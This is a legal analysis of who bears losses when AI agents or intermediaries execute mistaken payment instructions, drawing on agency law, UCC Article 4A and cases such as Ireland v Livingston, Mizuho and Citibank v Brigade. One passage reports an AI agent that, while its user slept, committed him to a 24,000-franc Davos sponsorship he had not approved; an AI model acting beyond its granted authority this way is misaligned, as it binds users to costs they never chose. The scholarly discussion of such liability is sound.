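Section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires an agent to stay within the authority the principal has given and to follow all the principal's lawful instructions. An agent who thinks an instruction is foolish can argue or resign, but cannot substitute a better one. It would therefore be harsh to hold the agent liable if the instruction turns out to be wrong.

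The Mississippi Supreme Court quoted Section 8.14 in *General American Life Insurance Company v. Stephen McCraw* (2007). Under that section, the principal must indemnify (reimburse) the agent for payments within the agent's actual authority and for losses that "fairly should be borne by the principal", unless the two have agreed otherwise. If a purchasing agent spends $100,000 of their own money on a firm's mistyped order, the firm must repay all of it. California's Labor Code, quoted in the National Law Review's *California Court Decides Employer Had No Obligation To Pay Employee's Attorney*, goes further for employees. An employer must cover what employees lose by following its directions, even unlawful ones, unless the employees believed at the time that the directions were unlawful.

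Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* (2011) offers a reason to leave such losses with the principal. People who choose to act through others benefit from that choice and should also bear its consequences, and a mistyped order is a highly foreseeable one.

The agent's other duties limit this protection. An agent must use the care and competence normal for such work under section 8.08, and must make a reasonable effort under section 8.11 to pass on facts the agent has reason to know the principal would want. LibreTexts' *Duties of Agents and Principals*, an open textbook, describes a duty to tell the principal all material facts that affect the principal's interests.

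Suppose the order in Case 1 to pay $100,000 goes to a human bookkeeper who has the supplier's $10,000 invoice on the desk. A bookkeeper who pays without mentioning the discrepancy complies with section 8.09 but probably breaches section 8.11. If the supplier has gone bankrupt and cannot return the excess, the firm could claim the $90,000 from the bookkeeper, though a court might well reduce the sum for the firm's own carelessness. A courier who carried the sealed order to the bank would also have followed instructions exactly, but would owe nothing because the courier, unlike the bookkeeper, could not have seen that the order was wrong.

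English law treats a bank more like the courier. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), criminals had tricked Mrs Philipp and her husband into having the bank send £700,000 from her account to the United Arab Emirates. She argued that the bank should have refused if it had reasonable grounds to think somebody was defrauding her. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a bank must promptly carry out a clear instruction from its customer. The bank's duty of care covers how it reads and executes the instruction, not whether the payment is wise.

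### When the order has two meanings

Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), an agent who receives an ambiguous instruction must follow the principal's intended meaning if the agent knows it. Otherwise, the agent must interpret the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the agent's duty to the principal.

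Open Casebook gives the example of a shop owner who hands an assistant $5 and asks for a cup of coffee. The assistant buys a $12,000 Italian espresso machine on the owner's account, so that there will always be good coffee. The assistant probably had no actual authority to buy the machine, since doing so is hardly a reasonable reading of a $5 request.

The right reading of an instruction can change after the principal gives it. In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015), the scholar responsible for drafting the Restatement, describes the agent's task as working out what the principal would wish at the moment the agent acts. On this view, a bookkeeper told to pay a supplier every month should at least ask before paying again if they learn that the firm has cancelled the service.

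The leading case on instructions with two equally reasonable readings is the House of Lords' *Ireland v. Livingston* (1872). Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, wrote to commission agents in Mauritius ordering 500 tons of sugar at a maximum price, and allowed 50 tons more or less if that helped them find a suitable ship. The agents could find only about 400 tons within the price and shipped that. Livingston refused it, saying he had ordered a single cargo of roughly 500 tons. The agents had understood that they could fill the order in parts.

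The Lords held that Livingston had to take the sugar. A principal who writes an order with two possible meanings is bound by the agent's choice between them if the agent made it in good faith. A New York court repeated the rule in *Kinnear v. Powell* (1893), a dispute over the freight rate for 25,000 cases bound for Calcutta. Under this rule, the person who worded the order loosely bears the loss, which seems fair when the agent has no practical way to ask what it means. A letter from Mauritius took weeks to reach Liverpool, and the sugar might have been sold to somebody else before a reply came back.

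By 1983 an agent could telephone or send a telex. That year the Court of Appeal decided *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank*, a dispute over a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller against specified documents. The court said that a party relying on its own reading of an ambiguous instruction must have acted reasonably. It added that if the ambiguity is plain on the face of the document and there is time, it may well be right for the agent to get the instruction clarified first. Even with this cautious wording, the decision considerably narrows *Ireland* for anyone who can reach the principal in seconds.

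The rule does not protect an intermediary that created the ambiguity. In *Equitable Trust v Dawson Partners* (House of Lords, 1927), London buyers had asked a bank to pay a seller in Batavia against a certificate of quality from "experts", in the plural. The bank cabled the terms in a code that used one word for both singular and plural. Its correspondent in Batavia paid on the certificate of a single expert, and the seller turned out to be a fraud. The bank sought an indemnity from the buyers and lost, because their instruction was clear and the bank's code had removed the distinction.

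An AI agent does something similar whenever it turns a sentence into a tool call. Suppose an employee of a firm writes "pay the March invoice if the goods have arrived", and the tool call has fields for payee, account and amount but none for conditions. The firm's instruction stated the condition clearly, so if the payment goes out before the goods arrive, the deployer should not be able to blame an ambiguity that its own software introduced.

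### A wrong letter on the wire to Kansas

Telegraph companies carried messages without knowing what they meant, and they priced their service accordingly. Western Union offered on its message form to "repeat" a telegram, by wiring it back to the first office for comparison, for an extra half of the regular rate. If the sender declined, the company limited its liability for mistakes to the price of the message.

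In 1887 Primrose, a wool dealer in Philadelphia, sent a coded telegram to his buying agent in Kansas and did not pay to have it repeated back to check for errors. In his code, "bay" meant that he had already bought wool. An operator changed it to "buy", a difference of one dot in Morse code, and the agent bought about 300,000 pounds of it. Primrose lost more than $20,000. In *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* (1894), the US Supreme Court enforced the company's limit on liability for unrepeated messages, so he could recover only the $1.15 he had paid for the telegram.

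Although this was an execution error, the intermediary paid almost nothing for it. The court thought the limit reasonable because the company charged little, could not know how much money depended on each message and had offered to repeat the message as a check for a small extra fee. Courts in several states refused to enforce similar terms. Repetition would probably have exposed the wrong letter before anybody bought wool, but it would not have insured Primrose, since the company capped its liability for repeated messages at fifty times the charge.

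Deployers could use much of this reasoning to defend their own liability limits. A firm that pays a small monthly fee for an agent and turns off its confirmation step looks rather like Primrose. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the telegraph operator saw a string of code words, whereas an AI agent reads the instruction, often has the invoice too, and can estimate how much is at stake.

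### 610,000 shares at one yen

The customer and the machine both failed in a Tokyo Stock Exchange case. Sumida's *Haftung der Börse für eine fehlerhaft unterlassene Handelsunterbrechung im Falle eines Mistrade* (2014) translates the Tokyo High Court's judgment into German and comments on it. On December 8, 2005, an employee of the brokerage Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share of J:COM for ¥610,000 but entered an order to sell 610,000 shares for ¥1 each. J:COM had issued only 14,500 shares. The screen displayed the warning "beyond price limit", and the employee pressed Enter twice.

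The order went in at 9:27:56. A colleague sent a cancellation at 9:29:21, after 1,822 shares had been sold, but an unknown bug stopped the exchange's system from processing it. Five further cancellations and three attempts to amend the order also failed. By 9:33:25 Mizuho had sold 43,535 shares, three times as many as existed. When it asked the exchange for help, the staff replied that participants must in principle cancel their own mistaken orders, but said they were looking for a solution. Mizuho started buying the shares back at 9:35:43 and finished at 9:37:17. Eight seconds later the exchange telephoned to say it would halt trading. Mizuho had lost almost ¥40 billion.

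The swapped numbers were a specification error, but the failed cancellation was an execution error, because Mizuho had given a correct instruction that the system did not carry out. In July 2013 the High Court held that the exchange had a contractual duty to supply a system that could process cancellations, and had broken that duty. The breach did not by itself make the exchange liable for the shares sold after 9:29:21, because its rules excluded liability except for intentional breach or gross negligence. The bug had caused no trouble for more than five years, and the parties disagreed about whether anyone could have found it, so the court did not consider the exchange grossly negligent.

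The court made the exchange pay for failing to halt abnormal trading. The exchange had the power to do so, and the judges held that it also had a duty to use that power properly. Its staff could easily have recognised the emergency by about 9:33:30 and could have stopped trading by 9:35:00, and their failure to do so was gross negligence. The court then reduced the damages by 30 percent, because the employee had swapped the numbers and Mizuho's order system had neither a limit on the number of shares nor a second check after a warning.

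The Tokyo Stock Exchange owed Mizuho Securities ¥10.7 billion plus interest, so Mizuho bore nearly three-quarters of its loss, excluding interest. The exchange had already paid ¥13.2 billion, including interest, after the trial court made a similar ruling in 2009, according to its own *Notice regarding judgment in litigation against Tokyo Stock Exchange Inc* (Mondo Visione, 2013). Japan's Supreme Court rejected both sides' appeals in September 2015, according to Mizuho Securities' *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc. ("TSE")* (2015).

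The result resembles last clear chance, an old common-law doctrine that put the whole loss on the party with the final opportunity to prevent it, even if somebody else was careless first. The Tokyo court, however, counted only the damage after 9:35 and made Mizuho share it. Sumida finds the choice of 9:35:00 poorly explained. Another Japanese scholar, Morita, called it too abstract and arbitrary, partly because the exchange would apparently have owed the same sum if Mizuho had never tried to cancel.

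The exchange could see the mistake from the order itself, which offered forty-two times the company's issued shares at ¥1 each. An order to pay a supplier $100,000 looks ordinary, so *Mizuho* gives the firm in Case 1 little help against an intermediary that saw only the order. The case would help the firm more if the firm had noticed the zero at once and told its agent to stop, and the agent had paid anyway.

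### How far the comparison stretches to software

Kleinberger (2011) describes American law as a system of "categories and consequences", in which calling someone an agent means that they owe the principal loyalty and that the principal has certain obligations to indemnify them. Software can neither owe loyalty nor be indemnified, and the Restatement treats it as an instrument of its user. The Restatement's comment adds that a malfunction has the same legal consequences for the user as the malfunction of any other instrument, even if neither the user nor the designer anticipated it.

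This can leave the user worse off than a person with a human assistant. The shop owner does not have to pay for the espresso machine unless the seller reasonably relied on a sign from the owner that the assistant had authority to buy it. If the owner's AI agent orders the machine, the owner cannot argue that it exceeded its authority, because the Restatement does not treat it as a legal agent. The owner must rely on the law of mistake, or on a rule like Article 8 of the Model Law in a country that has enacted it.

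Scholars who draw on agency law mostly accept that software is not an agent in the legal sense, and use the law to predict what will go wrong. Kolt considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may use any site, when it must report back or whether it may hand work to other agents. Agency law has long dealt with such questions about human agents, but Kolt doubts that its usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will do much to govern software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

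Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, go further and argue against applying agency law directly. They treat it as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and look to engineers for solutions. One solution is the application programming interface (API), a structured way for one program to send requests to another. A shop's or bank's API can refuse requests outside set limits, which may restrain software more reliably than the threat of damages restrains a person. In an earlier paper, Riedl and Desai noted that law and computer science both recognise the problem of under-specified instructions, but that computer scientists had paid too little attention to loyalty and to the third parties an agent deals with.

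This is sensible advice for a deployer deciding what to build, but it doesn't settle who pays the $90,000 if the deployer builds nothing. A court could still use the human duties as a measure of what a competent product does. If any decent bookkeeper would have mentioned the $10,000 invoice, a judge could ask whether a payment agent with access to the same invoice should have flagged it, even though the software itself owed no one a duty.

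Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a more definite rule for tort claims, based on who chose the method. At common law, an employer who controls how work is done is liable for a worker's torts, while a client who orders only a result is generally not liable for an independent contractor's. Yao would treat users like clients when they set a goal and let the agent decide how to reach it. If the agent chooses a method that is wrongful, financially binding or otherwise high-risk, liability should fall on the developer or deployer that left the agent free to choose it.

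Yao's example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he could not pay, and he eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao would check the logs to see whether the interface gave Heyneman a real chance to approve the sponsorship. If it did not, the companies that supplied the agent would be mainly at fault, though a user who knowingly grants blanket authority to spend may share the blame.

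Yao's rule fits Davos well and gives roughly the same result as the older law in Case 1. The employee chose both the payee and the sum, so the agent was close to a pure tool, and the firm would need to show a defect in the product. But Yao would also have agents describe any financially material act and get confirmation before carrying it out, and a missing confirmation step might count as a defect.

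The control test is poorly suited to claims about money, because courts developed it for injuries to strangers. Whether a principal must honour a contract depends on the agent's authority, and a self-employed broker can bind a client just as firmly as an employee can. American courts also often refuse to award tort damages for purely financial loss when the parties' contract could have addressed it. And because people use agents largely to avoid deciding how a task is done, the rule might make suppliers bear many losses that users could have prevented by adding a few words to the instruction.

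### The deployer in the agent's place

If the software cannot be the agent, perhaps the company behind it can. According to DeMott, the company is the user's agent only if it owes the user loyalty, acts on the user's behalf and is subject to the user's control.

One of DeMott's cases concerned Priceline, a website that let travellers bid for hotel rooms. It accepted a bid only if it could get a room for less, and it kept the difference without telling the traveller. Customers sued, arguing that Priceline was their travel agent and had taken a secret profit. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2013, partly because customers had no right to control how Priceline filled a bid.

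Users of an AI agent usually have more control than that, since they can often interrupt it mid-task and give new instructions. But they control the software, and it is less clear that they control the company that deploys it. A deployer that sells a general assistant to millions of people looks more like the telegraph company. One that offers to run a firm's accounts payable for a fee and follows the firm's payment policy looks more like a bookkeeper, and a disclaimer in its terms might not stop a court from treating it as one.

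For the mistyped sum in Case 1, treating the deployer as the firm's agent would not obviously help the firm. The deployer would have a duty to obey, and it could ask the firm to indemnify it if anyone sued over the payment. The firm's best argument would be that the deployer had a duty to pass on material facts. The deployer would reply that none of its employees saw the invoice, and the firm would answer that the deployer had built a system to read invoices in their place. If a company could avoid the duty by replacing the clerk who would have noticed the error with software, the law would reward it for knowing less. But the two sides can agree to narrower duties of care and information, so the contract may settle the point before a court reaches it.

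### Two open invoices

In Case 3, the firm owes both invoices, so paying the wrong one does not waste the $10,000. If the agent pays the invoice due in two months instead of the one due today, and the firm is charged a $300 late fee, the loss in dispute is $300.

A human bookkeeper would probably have to bear that sum, since "the open invoice" most naturally means the one due today. Under section 2.02, the bookkeeper would not have to bear it if the employee had told the bookkeeper that morning that the later invoice was the urgent one.

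Now suppose both invoices are due today with the same late fee, and the employee wanted one paid first because the supplier was withholding a delivery over it. The agent pays the other, and the delay costs the firm $2,000. The ledger had no record of the delivery problem. *Ireland* seems to protect the agent, since it chose one of two possible meanings in good faith.

But the Mauritius agents could not ask in time, whereas this agent could have sent a message and waited a minute. The remark in *European Asian Bank* covers ambiguity on the face of the document, and "the open invoice" looks clear until someone checks the ledger and finds two. The reason for the remark still applies to an agent that has seen both invoices. An agent with access to only one has no reason to ask, so under *Ireland* the firm should bear the loss.

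The firm also has to object promptly once it learns how its instruction was carried out. In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the High Court of Australia applied *Ireland* and held that a jury could infer the principals' consent to a contract from their failure to object within a reasonable time. A firm that receives a notice naming the invoice paid and says nothing for a month will have trouble arguing later that it meant the other one.

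A human bookkeeper who should have asked before acting would owe the firm the $2,000. To recover it from an AI agent's deployer, the firm has to show that the deployer promised a product that asks in such cases, or that a competent deployer would have built one. Even then, a clause like Western Union's may limit the claim to what the firm paid for the service.

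## How does Article 4A separate the customer's error from the bank's?

When a firm's agent pays the wrong sum, the bank that moved the money is usually easy to find and able to pay, but Article 4A gives the firm a claim against it only in limited circumstances. The result depends mainly on whether the bank's payment matched the order it received. The firm generally has to pay if the bank followed the order, even if the order was a mistake, and the bank generally bears any difference between the order and its payment.

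### What counts as a payment order

A payment order is an instruction to a bank to pay someone a fixed or determinable sum, or to have another bank pay it. The person who gives the order is its sender, the bank that gets it is the receiving bank, and the payee is the beneficiary. A transfer often takes several orders. If a firm tells Bank A to pay a supplier that has an account at Bank B, the firm is the sender of the first order and the originator of the transfer. Bank A is then the sender of a second order, to Bank B, and a mistake can arise in either one.

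The definition excludes some payments that an AI agent might make. A payment order cannot carry any condition except the time of payment, so "pay the March invoice if the goods have arrived" does not qualify. The definition also excludes transfers in which the payee draws on the payer's account, as an insurer may do to collect premiums. Article 4A does not cover most electronic payments by consumers, because it generally does not apply where the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act does, as the New Hampshire General Court's *Relationship to Electronic Fund Transfer Act* sets out. It does cover a firm's order to its bank to pay a supplier, so it applies to the five payment cases if the agent pays that way.

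Before Article 4A, judges settled disputes over wire transfers by borrowing from the law of checks or from general principles, and the drafters found the results unsatisfactory. According to the official comments, printed with the statute in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (1995), the drafters chose "precise and detailed rules" over "broadly stated, flexible principles" so that banks and customers could predict their risks, insure against them and price the service accordingly.

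The drafters also meant Article 4A's rules to be exclusive. *Bank Liability for Fraudulent Wire Transfers*, a University at Buffalo School of Law teaching note that cites decisions from 2023 and 2024, says Article 4A generally displaces claims that a bank was negligent or grossly negligent, and may displace a separate claim for breach of contract.

The customer cannot rely on agency law either. Section 4A-212, reproduced in the South Carolina Legislature's *Cancellation and amendment of payment order*, provides that a receiving bank is not the sender's agent and owes the sender only the duties in the article or in an express agreement. A bookkeeper who is told to pay $100,000 and has an invoice for $10,000 may be held responsible for not mentioning the discrepancy, but a bank that carries out the same order has no general duty to mention it.

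### When the sender makes the mistake

The official comments give three examples of a sender's error. The sender puts the wrong account number in the order, orders $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, or sends the same order twice. The bank may have no way of knowing that anything is wrong, since the second of two identical orders could be a genuine second payment. The sender must therefore pay the bank what it ordered and try to recover the money from whoever received it. (A separate rule, section 4A-207, applies when the order also gives a name that does not match the account number.)

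In Case 1, then, the firm owes its bank the full $100,000. In Case 4, if the agent sent two orders, the firm owes $20,000.

Section 4A-205 makes an exception. It moves the loss to the bank if all of these things are true:

1. The bank and the customer had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, and the sender transmitted the order under it.
2. The sender followed the procedure.
3. The bank did not.
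4. The bank would have caught the error if it had.

The sender has to prove that it complied and that the bank would have caught the mistake if it had complied too. If the sender proves both, it owes nothing for a duplicate or for a payment to the wrong person, and for an overpayment it owes only what it meant to pay. The sender that ordered $1,000,000 by mistake would pay $1,000, and the bank would have to pursue the beneficiary for the other $999,000.

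The comments in the South Carolina Senate's journal describe how such procedures might work. The parties could agree that the bank will ask for special confirmation before it pays an account the sender does not normally use. They could assign different codes to different dollar amounts, so that the bank could catch a $1,000,000 order sent with the code for a small payment. Or the sender could give every order its own number, and the bank's computer could flag any repeated number.

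The drafters put the loss on the bank under this exception "on a last-clear-chance theory", even if the sender was careless, because the bank had agreed to run a check and skipped it. The Tokyo court in *Mizuho* applied a similar idea to an obvious error, and then divided the loss. Under section 4A-205, an obvious error does not shift the loss to the bank without an agreed procedure, and the customer's carelessness in writing the order does not reduce its recovery.

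A bank can easily avoid the exception. It need not offer an error-detection procedure, and section 4A-501 lets the parties vary the rule by agreement, so a bank can offer one without accepting the liability that would ordinarily come with it. A firm whose bank sends duplicate alerts may therefore still bear the loss from a duplicate payment, depending on the account agreement.

### Would the check have caught an AI agent's error?

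The fourth condition may also be hard to meet when software prepares the order. Suppose the firm and its bank use one code for payments up to $50,000 and another for larger ones. If a human clerk looks up the code for a $10,000 payment and then types an extra zero, the code and amount will disagree, and the bank should notice. In Case 1, the employee gives an AI agent the figure of $100,000, and the agent selects the code that matches it, so the bank could follow the procedure and still pay. The firm would have a better chance of meeting the condition if the code came from a separate source, such as the approved purchase order.

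Whether the firm or the bank bears the loss from a duplicate payment may depend on a similar detail, a line in the deployer's code. Suppose the agent in Case 4 sends an order, loses its connection before the bank replies and tries again. If the retry carries the same order number, a bank that had agreed to check numbers should reject it. If the bank pays anyway, the firm owes $10,000 and the bank must recover the rest. But if the agent generates a new number for every attempt, the bank sees two valid orders, and the firm owes $20,000.

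Virginia amended many of its Article 4A provisions in 2024, but according to the legislative history in the Code of Virginia's *Issue and Acceptance of Payment Order*, section 4A-205 still stands as enacted in 1990. It has no provision for orders that software composes. The test is whether the order matches what the sender "intended", which should help a firm whose agent turned a correct $10,000 instruction into a $100,000 order, if the other conditions are met.

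### Stopping or reporting a mistake

Under section 4A-211, a firm that spots the extra zero can cancel the order if the bank gets notice in time to act on it before accepting the order, and if the notice passes any security procedure the parties use. A bank cannot accept an order that its customer has cancelled, so if it pays anyway, the firm does not owe the money. This is better protection than Mizuho had when a bug blocked its cancellations.

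The firm may have very little time to cancel an order. Its bank accepts the order by sending its own order onward, and after that the firm can cancel only with the bank's agreement, unless the rules of the transfer system provide otherwise. The order sent to the next bank must be cancelled too. The beneficiary's bank can agree to cancellation only if the order was unauthorized, was a duplicate, went to a person not entitled to the money or exceeded the sum due. Even then it may refuse, because agreeing could annoy its own customer.

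The comments in the South Carolina Legislature's text include an example very close to Case 1. The originator owes $10,000 but orders $1,000,000, and the banks agree to cancel after the beneficiary's bank has accepted. The beneficiary's bank can reclaim the payment, though the beneficiary might keep the $10,000 it was owed. If it does, that $10,000 cost passes back along the chain to the originator. A sender that asks for such a cancellation must also cover the bank's losses and expenses from it, including reasonable attorney's fees, unless the two have agreed otherwise.

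Section 4A-205 also requires a sender relying on the exception to use ordinary care to discover its mistake once the bank reports that it has accepted the order or debited the account. The sender must tell the bank about the mistake within a reasonable time, which cannot exceed 90 days. If it delays, it is liable for any loss the bank can prove the delay caused, up to the amount of the order. Suppose the supplier could have repaid the money during the first month but then went bankrupt. A firm that should have noticed the error in the first week but reported it in the second month would have to compensate the bank. If the supplier had been unable to repay from the start, the delay would have caused the bank no loss.

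### When the bank makes the mistake

Section 4A-303 instead places the loss initially on the bank when the bank makes the error. If a customer orders a payment of $1,000,000 and its bank orders $2,000,000, or orders $1,000,000 twice, the customer owes only $1,000,000. If the customer names account 12345 and the bank pays account 12346, the customer owes nothing. If the bank sends too little, it can collect only the smaller sum until it makes up the shortfall. The customer does not have to show that the bank was careless or that the two had agreed on a procedure for catching errors.

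A customer also loses less by reporting late when the error was the bank's. The same 90-day limit applies, but under section 4A-304 a customer that misses it loses only interest on its refund. Any objection to the debit has a much longer deadline under section 4A-505. In the South Carolina Senate's text, a customer loses the right to contest the debit if it does not object within a year of receiving a notice that identifies the payment.

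The customer may still have to cover the bank's overpayment if it went toward a debt the customer owed. Suppose the customer owed the beneficiary $2,000,000, and the beneficiary took the extra $1,000,000 in good faith as payment of that debt. The law may let the beneficiary keep it. The bank would then be subrogated to the beneficiary's claim, meaning it takes over the beneficiary's right to collect the second $1,000,000 from the customer.

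Article 4A also includes what its drafters call a "money-back guarantee". If a transfer never reaches the beneficiary's bank, or that bank doesn't accept it, the customer owes nothing and gets back anything it has already paid, with interest. But if the customer chose an intermediary bank, and that bank failed to pass on the payment and then became unable to refund it, the customer bears the loss. An AI agent that picks an intermediary bank to save a few dollars in fees could expose its user to this risk.

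### Errors between the customer and the bank

Many orders reach the receiving bank through a third party's system. Section 4A-206 treats that system as the sender's agent for transmitting the order. If the system changes the order, the sender is responsible for the changed version.

The comments give the example of an automated clearing house, which processes payments for a group of banks. A customer's bank submits a payment of $100,000, and a faulty machine or a human error changes the amount to $1,000,000. The bank has then issued an order for $1,000,000 and is liable to the next bank for that amount. Its customer ordered only $100,000 and so would owe only that amount under section 4A-303. The result changes if a Federal Reserve Bank runs the clearing house, because the Reserve Bank then counts as a bank in the chain and the mistake is its own erroneous execution.

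An AI agent on the customer's side seems to lead to the same result as a faulty transmission system, although it does not fit section 4A-206 neatly. The section assumes that somebody has already written a payment order and the system only delivers it, whereas an agent told to "pay the supplier's invoice" writes the order itself. But the comments also state that, under ordinary agency law, a sender must honour an order its own agent transmits. If software is only an instrument, as Seng and Tan argue, the order is more simply the firm's own. On any of these views, the bank can treat an order for $100,000 as the firm's order for that amount.

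The firm's most promising reply is that it never authorised the larger sum. But if the bank checked the order through a commercially reasonable security procedure, the firm may have to pay even if the order was unauthorised.

Now move the agent to the other side. Suppose the bank offers its customers an AI assistant, and an employee writes "pay the supplier $10,000". A payment order can be oral or electronic, so the sentence itself may be the order. If the assistant then instructs the next bank to pay $100,000, the bank has executed its customer's order in the wrong amount, and the firm owes $10,000. The language model and the slip could be identical in both situations:

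| What went wrong | Whose error | Firm owes its bank | Who must pursue the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee types $100,000 for $10,000 (Case 1) | Sender's | $100,000 | Firm |
| Firm's agent turns $10,000 into $100,000 | Sender's | $100,000 | Firm |
| Bank's agent turns $10,000 into $100,000 | Bank's | $10,000 | Bank |
| Firm's agent sends two orders (Case 4) | Sender's | $20,000 | Firm |
| Bank pays one order twice | Bank's | $10,000 | Bank |

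The table assumes that the exception in section 4A-205 does not apply and that the bank and the customer agree on when the customer gave its order. They may disagree about this when the customer uses a bank's assistant. If the assistant displays "Pay $100,000?" and the employee presses "confirm" without reading it, the bank will argue that the confirmed figure was the order, which would make the error the customer's instead of the bank's. Banks may also write terms under which the assistant acts for the customer until the customer approves an order.

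Case 3 might not produce a payment order. "Pay the open invoice" identifies a determinable sum if only one invoice is open. If two are open for different sums, it is hard to see how the bank could have determined the amount, and a court might have to resolve the dispute under the contract for the assistant rather than Article 4A.

### A lost telex and a $2.1 million charter

A payment error sometimes causes other losses larger than the amount missing from the account. In the Seventh Circuit's *EVRA Corp. v. Swiss Bank Corp* (1982), a lost payment order for $27,000 led to a claim for $2.1 million.

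Hyman-Michaels, a scrap-metal dealer in Chicago, chartered a ship called the *Pandora* in 1972 at a low fixed rate. By April 1973 market rates had doubled. The owner could cancel if a payment came late, and had already tried to once, after Hyman-Michaels mailed a check to keep using the money for the two weeks or so the check took to clear. On April 25, perhaps a day before the next payment was due, Hyman-Michaels asked its bank to wire the $27,000 to Geneva.

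The bank's London office could not get through to Swiss Bank's main telex line, so it sent the message to a machine in Swiss Bank's foreign exchange department. The machine signalled that it was receiving the message, but Swiss Bank never acted on it. The machine may have run out of paper, or somebody may have failed to pass the message on. The owner cancelled the charter on April 27. Hyman-Michaels let the banks look for the telex instead of sending the money another way. When Swiss Bank offered the payment on May 2, the owner's bank refused it.

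A trial judge found Swiss Bank negligent and awarded the $2.1 million, nearly all of it for lost profits. The Seventh Circuit reversed. It relied on *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late but did not have to pay for the mill's lost profits, because nobody had told the carrier that the mill would stand idle. Swiss Bank likewise did not know how much depended on the $27,000. The court read *Hadley* as placing a loss on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider. Hyman-Michaels knew what was at stake and could have paid a few days earlier.

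The drafters of Article 4A agreed with the outcome in *Evra* but wanted a stricter limit on banks' liability. *Hadley* suggests that a bank might be liable for lost profits if its customer had warned it of the consequences. The comments in the South Carolina Senate's journal reject this because the staff who process orders are not the right people to weigh such a risk against the price of a transfer. They quote a banking industry brief in *Evra*, which argued that no bank would accept potential liability in the millions for a $3.25 fee.

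Under section 4A-305, a bank that pays late owes interest for the delay. If it breaches its duties in other ways, for example by sending an order that does not match the customer's, it owes the customer's expenses and lost interest. The customer can also recover reasonable attorney's fees if it demanded compensation before suing and the bank refused. The bank owes lost profits and other consequential damages only if it expressly agreed in writing to cover them. It cannot reduce its liability for interest and expenses by contract.

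If a bank sends a supplier $1,000 instead of the $10,000 a firm told it to pay, and the supplier then withholds parts the firm needs to fill a $300,000 order, the firm ordinarily cannot make the bank pay for the lost order. Software that reads invoices and contracts may weaken one of the drafters' arguments by making it easier to find out what is at stake in a particular payment. But it does not weaken their argument about price, because a bank that had to insure every customer's business against a failed transfer would still charge all of them more.

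### Recovering the money from the payee

Whoever bears the loss under these rules can usually try to recover it from the payee. Under New York's general rule, someone who pays by mistake can recover the money however careless they were, unless the recipient has changed its position so much in reliance on the payment that making it repay would be unjust.

New York makes an exception called discharge for value. A creditor that receives money in payment of a debt may keep it, even if the payer sent it by mistake, so long as the creditor had no notice of the mistake and had not misled anyone. The state's highest court adopted this rule for wire transfers in *Banque Worms v. BankAmerica International* (1991). Spedley Securities had told its bank to repay a loan from Banque Worms, then told it to pay somebody else instead. The bank sent Banque Worms nearly $2 million anyway. The court let Banque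 Worms keep the money because Spedley owed it and Banque Worms had demanded it. The court wanted creditors to be able to treat a completed wire transfer as final.

A much larger mistake tested the limits of that rule in the Second Circuit's *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022). Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On August 11, 2020, Revlon wanted to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest. The easiest way to do this in Citibank's software was to enter the transaction as a repayment of the whole loan and direct the principal to an internal account so that it never left the bank.

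The software's instructions required staff to tick three boxes and enter the internal account number for each. The employee who set up the transaction ticked only one. Two others, including a senior manager, reviewed and approved the work. The program warned that "funds will be sent out of the bank" but gave no amount, and the staff did intend to send the interest. The program then sent the lenders $894 million of Citibank's own money.

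The next morning the senior manager told colleagues that the software was "not working properly", but later that day he learned that it had followed the boxes as staff had filled them in. The staff had made a specification error in instructing the program, though they first took it for an execution error. As between Revlon and Citibank, it was a mistaken execution, because Revlon had asked only to pay interest.

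Some lenders returned about $385 million. Fund managers acting for 126 others refused to return roughly $500 million, and the trial court let them keep it. Each lender had received exactly what Revlon owed it, and the judge thought it reasonable to believe that a sophisticated bank had meant to repay the loan.

The Second Circuit vacated that judgment for two reasons. First, the managers had enough warning that they should have made inquiries. Citibank had not given the advance notice of repayment that the loan agreement required. The managers believed Revlon was deeply insolvent, and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 percent of face value, so Revlon could have bought back some of the debt for far less. Four days earlier, Revlon had made other creditors an offer designed to keep this loan from falling due early. The court held that a prudent investor with something to lose would have called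 Citibank. Second, the loan was not due for another three years, and the court read *Banque Worms* as protecting only creditors with a present right to the money.

The test for notice is what a prudent person would have concluded from the information available, whatever the recipient actually thought. The court applied it even to the six of the ten managers who had not realised that the principal had arrived until Citibank told them about the mistake. When a supplier's software processes incoming payments, this test should be easier to apply than the *Quoine* majority's inquiry into a programmer's state of mind. A supplier whose records show one invoice for $10,000 and a receipt of $100,000 has reason to ask about the difference, even if no person looked at them.

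In Case 1, the firm did not owe the supplier the extra $90,000, so discharge for value would not protect the supplier. It would have to return the money unless it had changed its position in reliance on the payment. If the firm owed the supplier another $90,000 that was already due, the supplier might keep the full payment. The firm would then have paid that debt sooner than it meant to, which may hurt its cash flow but does not leave it $90,000 poorer. If that debt were not due until next year, the Second Circuit's reading would favour the firm. The same analysis applies to the second $10,000 in Case 4.

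Sections 4A-205 and 4A-303 matter most when the supplier has spent the money and gone bankrupt. Even a good legal claim is then worth little, and the party that must pursue the supplier bears whatever it doesn't recover.

### The claim against the agent's supplier

Suppose the firm's agent ordered the payment twice, the bank followed both orders, and the supplier cannot repay the second $10,000. Article 4A settles who bears the loss between the firm and its bank, but not between the firm and the deployer. The comments on section 4A-206 treat transmission systems the same way. The sender is responsible to the bank for the system's error, and any claim the sender has against the system depends on their contract, the system's rules or other law.

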